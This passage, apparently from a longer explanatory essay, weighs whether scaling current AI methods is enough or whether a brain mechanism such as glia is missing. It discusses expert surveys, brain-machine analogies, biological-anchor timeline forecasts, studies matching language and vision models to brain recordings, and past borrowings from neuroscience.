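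A larger survey shows how much the wording of a question can affect the answer. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds much the same, and their answers gave 2116. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

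Expert opinion is most informative when experts have been right about similar questions, and forecasters have repeatedly both overestimated and underestimated AI. Researchers do know things outsiders don't, including which ideas have failed in unpublished work. A majority of 76 percent is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain that scaling current methods will suffice, but it gives very little reason to favour one missing ingredient over another.

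Many of the people in this dispute also have money or careers at stake. AI companies have raised and spent enormous sums expecting larger systems to keep improving, and many of their employees own shares. In his interview with Sutskever, Patel mentioned public estimates that a company like OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

On the other side, Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, and its case to investors depends on new ideas mattering more than size. LeCun's new company raised about $1 billion in 2026 to develop world models. Marblestone's organisation supports brain mapping, and he thinks the field needs hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars. Marcus has founded AI companies and writes books and a newsletter critical of the industry's approach. University researchers can't afford to train the largest models, so they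 have reason to hope other work still matters.

A public experiment such as BabyLM, whose results anyone can check, therefore deserves more weight than a confident prediction from either side. This doesn't make anyone's argument wrong.

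## What analogies between brains and machines can establish

Much of the argument over glia rests on comparisons instead of experiments. Each comparison establishes something, but usually less than the person making it wants. People who trust scaling say the brain proves intelligence can come from cells that follow learning rules, and that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. People who suspect a missing mechanism say the brain is the only working example, so anything it has that AI lacks could be that mechanism.

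### The brain as an existence proof

The scaling side's favourite argument has three steps:

1. Human brains reason.
2. A brain is a physical object made of cells, which change according to rules as it learns.
3. Engineers could in principle build a machine that does whatever such an object does.

It follows that a machine could reason as well as a person. Most researchers accept all three steps, but a few people, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, reject step 3. Penrose thinks the brain relies on physics that no computer can calculate.

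But the conclusion is only that some machine could do it, not that a transformer could or that anyone could afford it. People had always known from birds that something heavier than air could fly, but nobody built a working powered aeroplane until 1903. The cells in step 2 also include glia. No human brain has ever worked without them, so we can't use the brain to prove that neurons alone are enough. The finding that the human brain is roughly a scaled-up primate brain doesn't prove it either, because evolution added both kinds of cell.

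### Aeroplanes and birds

The aeroplane analogy is a reply to people who think a machine has to work like a brain. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings like birds, so a machine can produce a result without copying the way nature does it. If reasoning is also defined by its results, a machine might reason without copying the brain.

Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, which refutes the general rule that engineers must copy the only natural example. But engineers could drop flapping because they knew what it was for. Around 1800 George Cayley worked out that flight requires lift and thrust, and that separate parts can supply them. Flapping wings supply both, whereas an aeroplane gets lift from a fixed wing and thrust from an engine. Nobody has a comparable theory of reasoning, so nobody can say as confidently which parts of the brain a machine can do without.

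The Wright brothers also learned from birds. Wilbur noticed that buzzards kept their balance by twisting their wingtips, and the brothers built wings that twisted. Orville later compared learning to fly from a bird to learning magic from a magician, since the important movements are obvious only to someone who already knows what to look for.

Aeroplanes carry hundreds of passengers across oceans, but they still can't land on a branch as a bird can. Similarly, a language model might solve research problems and still need thousands of times as much text as a child does.

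### The only working example

The argument for a missing mechanism starts from the claim that only brains reason at a human level. Brains contain glia and artificial networks don't, so the lack of glia may be holding AI back.

John Stuart Mill described a sound version of this reasoning in 1843. If two cases differ in only one way, and an effect occurs in only one of them, that difference is the cause or part of it. But brains and artificial networks differ in many ways. Brains sleep, run on sugar, send spikes, and develop in bodies among other people. If one of 1,000 such differences were responsible, each would start with a 0.1 percent chance of being the cause.

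Comparisons with other animals can shorten the list. Crows can solve puzzles with several steps without the six-layered cortex of mammals, so that kind of cortex can't be essential for such puzzles. Crows do have glia, so the comparison doesn't rule glia out. The roundworm *C. elegans* also has glia but can't solve such puzzles, so glia alone are not enough.

The claim that only brains reason at a human level was much easier to defend in 2020 than it is now that AI systems solve research-level mathematics problems. A similar claim about learning from little data is still plausible, so people who make such claims should say which ability they mean.

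### Forecasts from biological quantities

If the brain shows that human-level reasoning is possible, it might also help us estimate when machines will achieve it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec put the brain at about 10¹³ operations per second and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010. Ajeya Cotra's much more elaborate 2020 report considered several biological quantities besides the lifetime estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP described earlier. The largest was the computation done by all nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She combined these quantities with estimates of future budgets and hardware to reach a median date of about 2050 for AI that would transform the world.

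Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, attacked this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that the amount of a resource a brain uses is weak evidence of how much a differently designed machine would need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should have expected human-level AI as soon as computers could draw 20 watts. The amount of computation required depends on the algorithm, and researchers keep finding better ones. Yudkowsky expected methods to change so much before human-level AI arrived that a calculation based on those of 2020 would be of little use.

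Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the foundation that had commissioned the report, replied that he used it mainly as a bound. The report estimates when companies could afford to train such an AI by brute force with roughly current methods. If somebody finds a better method first, the AI will come sooner. This defence is reasonable, but the bound holds only if brute force would eventually work. Someone who thinks AI lacks an essential mechanism denies that it would, so Cotra's estimate can't be used to argue against them.

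Later evidence supports Yudkowsky on the importance of algorithms. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years, but Ho and colleagues later estimated that it halved every eight months for language models. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement 16-fold, compared with about 33,000-fold for every eight months. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040.

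*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* argues that Cotra double-counted the inefficiency of computers in her lifetime estimate, which she gave only 5 percent of the weight. She added a factor of 1,000 for computers, partly because human inventions tend to use much more energy than their natural counterparts. But at 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule, a computer doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second draws 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times as much as a brain, so this inefficiency already appears in the electricity bill. The objection seems right if the computer uses the brain's own learning algorithm, as the essay assumes. A network with a worse algorithm could still need the extra factor of 1,000.

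### Predicting brain recordings from networks

Researchers can also compare brains and networks directly, by checking whether similar things happen inside them. The best-known study of this kind for language is by Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*. They tested 43 language models against recordings from people who were reading or listening. The method has five steps:

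1. People read or hear some sentences while a brain scanner or implanted electrodes record their brain activity.
2. The network processes the same sentences, and the researchers record the activity of its units.
3. For each place in the brain, they use regression to find the weights that best predict the recording from the units.
4. They use these weights to predict the responses to sentences they had left out, and calculate the correlation between prediction and recording.
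5. They divide this correlation by a ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach with such noisy data.

The prediction in step 3 is a weighted sum of the units' activity, like the sum inside an artificial neuron. A layer of GPT2-XL, the model that did best overall, has 1,600 units, each with its own weight, but the larger of the two reading experiments had only 384 sentences. With more weights than sentences, the regression could fit the sentences it was given almost perfectly even if the units were irrelevant, so it has to be tested on sentences left out of the fit.

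GPT2-XL reached nearly 100 percent of the ceiling on two of the three datasets, but those ceilings were correlations of only 0.32 and 0.17. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10 percent (0.32²) of the variation in the recordings. On the third dataset, from people listening to stories, GPT2-XL reached 32 percent of a ceiling of 0.20.

Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better, while scores on other language tasks were unrelated to the match. Schrimpf and his colleagues concluded that prediction is central to how the brain understands language. They also found that an untrained GPT2-XL scored 51 percent on average for matching the brain, which they took as a sign that the transformer's design is somewhat brain-like.

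### Why good predictions may not mean shared mechanisms

A sundial's shadow predicts the position of a quartz watch's hands, although the two have no mechanism in common. Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues made a similar objection to comparisons between neural networks and brains in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). Objects with the same shape often have similar textures, so a network that recognises objects by texture could predict activity in a brain that recognises them by shape. Researchers can tell the two apart with a picture of a cat that has an elephant's skin, which most people call a cat and many networks call an elephant. Bowers's group wants more experiments like this, which change one feature at a time, and fewer scores based on large collections of ordinary pictures.

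A high score is likely if a network works like the brain, but also fairly likely if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is not far above 1.

The language results had a more specific problem. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same three datasets. Idan Blank worked on both this paper and the 2021 study. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading, and the 2021 study chose its left-out sentences at random, so many came from the same passages as sentences used to fit the weights. Feghhi's group built a model that contained no information about words, only about which scans came close together in the same passage. It predicted the reading data better than GPT2-XL did. In the larger experiment, it accounted for about 82 percent of what GPT2-XL had explained.

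They left out whole passages instead. Sentence length and position in the passage then explained everything the untrained network had predicted, which undermines the claim that the transformer's design is brain-like. The same two features and the meanings of individual words explained most of what the trained network predicted, with context and grammar adding a little.

Newer work supports the same conclusion. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used brain recordings from 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Language models matched brain activity in all three languages, but the match hardly changed from one layer of the network to the next. Representations of words that took account of context did not consistently match better than fixed ones.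 If the match came from the way transformers process sentences, layer and context should both have made more difference. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers a related explanation, that language models fit brain data because they discover generally useful features of language, not because the brain is also predicting the next word.

Still, the match is probably more than an accident of the method. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that random features reached a correlation of only about 0.04 with brain recordings, no matter how many were used, so having many units isn't enough to produce a good match. *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) compared 28 models and found that the larger the model, the more its match with the left side of the brain exceeded its match with the right. Most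 people process language mainly on the left, and nobody had built that into the models.

The best evidence that the match between language models and brain recordings matters comes from an experiment that weakened it. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to match brain recordings poorly while still predicting text. These models did worse on language tests than control models that kept the match. Whatever the brain and the models share therefore seems useful for language, but it could be information about word meanings and grammar, which two quite different mechanisms might both need. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), there is currently no criterion for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

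Researchers may be able to test models more thoroughly against simpler parts of the nervous system. Aran Nayebi, who works on AI and neuroscience at Carnegie Mellon University, told Middlebrooks that researchers should check whether a retina model's internal parts correspond to the retina's intermediate cells, as well as whether the model predicts the retina's output (*Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test*, 2025). Checking the internal parts is much harder for the language areas of the human brain, where nobody knows the intermediate steps.

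### Where the match stops improving

If networks came to resemble brains more closely as they grew, that would suggest that scaling leads towards the brain's methods. Early results supported this idea. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) reported that predictions of brain scans improved by about 15 percent as models grew from 125 million to 30 billion weights. This 240-fold increase is nearly eight doublings, so each doubling improved predictions by slightly less than 2 percent.

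But a larger model also gives the regression more units. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study that controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size, and the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, used 128 units from every model and also found that size did not reliably predict the match.

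AlKhamissi's group followed eight models through training on about 300 billion tokens. The models' match with human brain activity rose sharply, peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens, and levelled off or declined. It tracked their progress in grammar more closely than their progress in reasoning and knowledge of the world, which continued long after the peak. Once the models were better than people at guessing the next word, they also became worse at predicting how long people spend reading each word.

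Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, found that the benefit of size is limited too. Models with 3 billion weights predicted the brain activity of nine people about as well as models with up to 14 billion, while those with 1 to 1.5 billion did clearly worse. Compressing the models damaged their handling of grammar but usually didn't change how well they predicted brain activity. So although both abilities improve together during training, predicting brain activity doesn't seem to depend on all of a model's grammatical ability.

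Vision shows the difference between behaviour and mechanism more clearly. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks to recognise objects. They compared them with recordings from the visual areas of primate brains, and with the mistakes primates make. With C as the training compute divided by 10¹³ FLOP, the scores followed these formulas:

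match with brain activity = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16

match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06

| Training compute (FLOP) | Match with brain activity | Match with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 10²³ | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The formula for behaviour approaches a perfect score of 1 when extrapolated, while the formula for brain activity never rises above 0.48. If both trends continue, larger networks will make nearly the same judgments as primates, but their internal activity will not become much more like that of primate brains. The aeroplane analogy would suggest the same outcome.

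A missing mechanism could explain the plateau, but so could noisy recordings or the wrong training task, and none of the results points to glia. Most of the language studies used fMRI, which measures blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. Astrocytes help to control blood flow, so even a perfect match with a scan wouldn't show which cells did the computation.

These studies also provide little evidence about reasoning, because most looked at the brain's language network. This network responds weakly or not at all to arithmetic, and people who lose language after damage to it can often still do mathematics. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) treats the match as evidence of some correspondence with that network, but not a one-to-one correspondence. To learn whether AI reasons as people do, researchers would have to compare models with the brain areas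 people use to solve problems, as AlKhamissi's group suggests.

### What AI has borrowed from neuroscience

The history of AI gives some idea of how much neuroscience engineers have needed. The clearest case of borrowing from neuroscience is the convolutional network, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in the visual cortex of cats responded to an edge in one place, while others responded to a similar edge anywhere within a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers based on these two kinds of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten digits.

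A convolutional network detects the same small pattern anywhere in an image. Suppose an image has 100 × 100 pixels and the next layer has one unit per pixel. Connecting every pixel to every unit takes 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, weights. If each unit connects only to a 5 × 5 patch and all the units share the same weights, the layer needs 25. The sharing was an engineer's shortcut and didn't come from the brain, where a cell in one part can't copy its synapses from a cell in another.

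The borrowed design also mattered less with scale. Gokce and Schrimpf found that convolutional networks matched the brain better than transformers when both were trained on few images, but the difference mostly disappeared with enough data. If glia ever inspire a useful design, it may likewise help by reducing the data a network needs.

In reinforcement learning, influence ran both ways. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, building on psychologists' theories of how animals learn, developed a method that learns from errors in predicting reward:

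error = reward now + value of the next moment − value of this moment

The value of a moment is how much reward the learner expects from then on. Suppose a light comes on unexpectedly, and juice worth 1 follows. The errors are then:

| | When the light comes on | When the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | +1 |
| After learning | +1 | 0 |
| After learning, but no juice comes | +1 | −1 |

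In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when the monkeys got juice they didn't expect. Once the monkeys had learned that a light signalled juice, the neurons fired at the light instead, and they fell briefly silent if no juice came. Peter Dayan, Read Montague and Terrence Sejnowski recognised this pattern as the error signal from the engineers' equation.

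Another example began in 2017, when AI researchers improved the method by having a network learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. In 2020 a team from DeepMind and Harvard reported signs that mouse brains do the same. The mice's dopamine neurons differed in how large a reward had to be before they responded to it as better than expected.

The transformer came from work on machine translation and drew much less on ideas about the brain, although the term "attention" comes from psychology. Researchers later proposed ways a brain might carry out self-attention, using astrocytes or the hippocampus.

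None of these advances required a full account of the cells involved. Fukushima used a rough description of two kinds of cell that was already about twenty years old. Sutton and Barto had their equation before anyone knew that it described the activity of dopamine neurons. If research on glia leads to something useful, engineers will probably need only a similarly rough idea, such as a slow signal that controls which memories become permanent, and they can try that today. These examples offer no good precedent for the claim that AI will stall until somebody works out how glia and neurons interact.

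However, three cases are too few to rule it out, and these are the famous ones. Nobody keeps a list of the neuroscience ideas that engineers tried and abandoned, or of the ones they never heard about.

### The case for studying brains anyway

Studying brains could be worthwhile even if AI doesn't need it. The best case for this is *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), by Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and 26 colleagues, including LeCun, Marblestone and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They argue that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement, and that language and abstract reasoning are recent additions built on those abilities, so a machine that could handle the physical world as well as a mouse would have most of what it needs for human-level intelligence. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which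 an artificial animal has to behave like a real one of the same species, even in unfamiliar situations.

They also cite energy use. By their figures, training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt brain for about 5,700 years. The comparison is somewhat unfair because one trained model can serve millions of people, but the brain clearly uses very little energy to do something engineers would like to copy.

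The argument that intelligence must be built on animal skills has become harder to defend since 2023, because AI systems have made great progress in mathematics and programming without first learning to move like a mouse. The arguments based on energy use and on learning from little data have held up better, because AI is still much less efficient than people in both respects.

Most of this programme doesn't involve copying cells. Nayebi describes his version as finding the abstractions in biology that are useful for intelligent behaviour and could run on any hardware, without imitating every biological detail. Astrocytes could supply such an abstraction, and the slow tally in the zebrafish is a simple example. But Zador thinks neuroscience is essential to AI without expecting much from glia.
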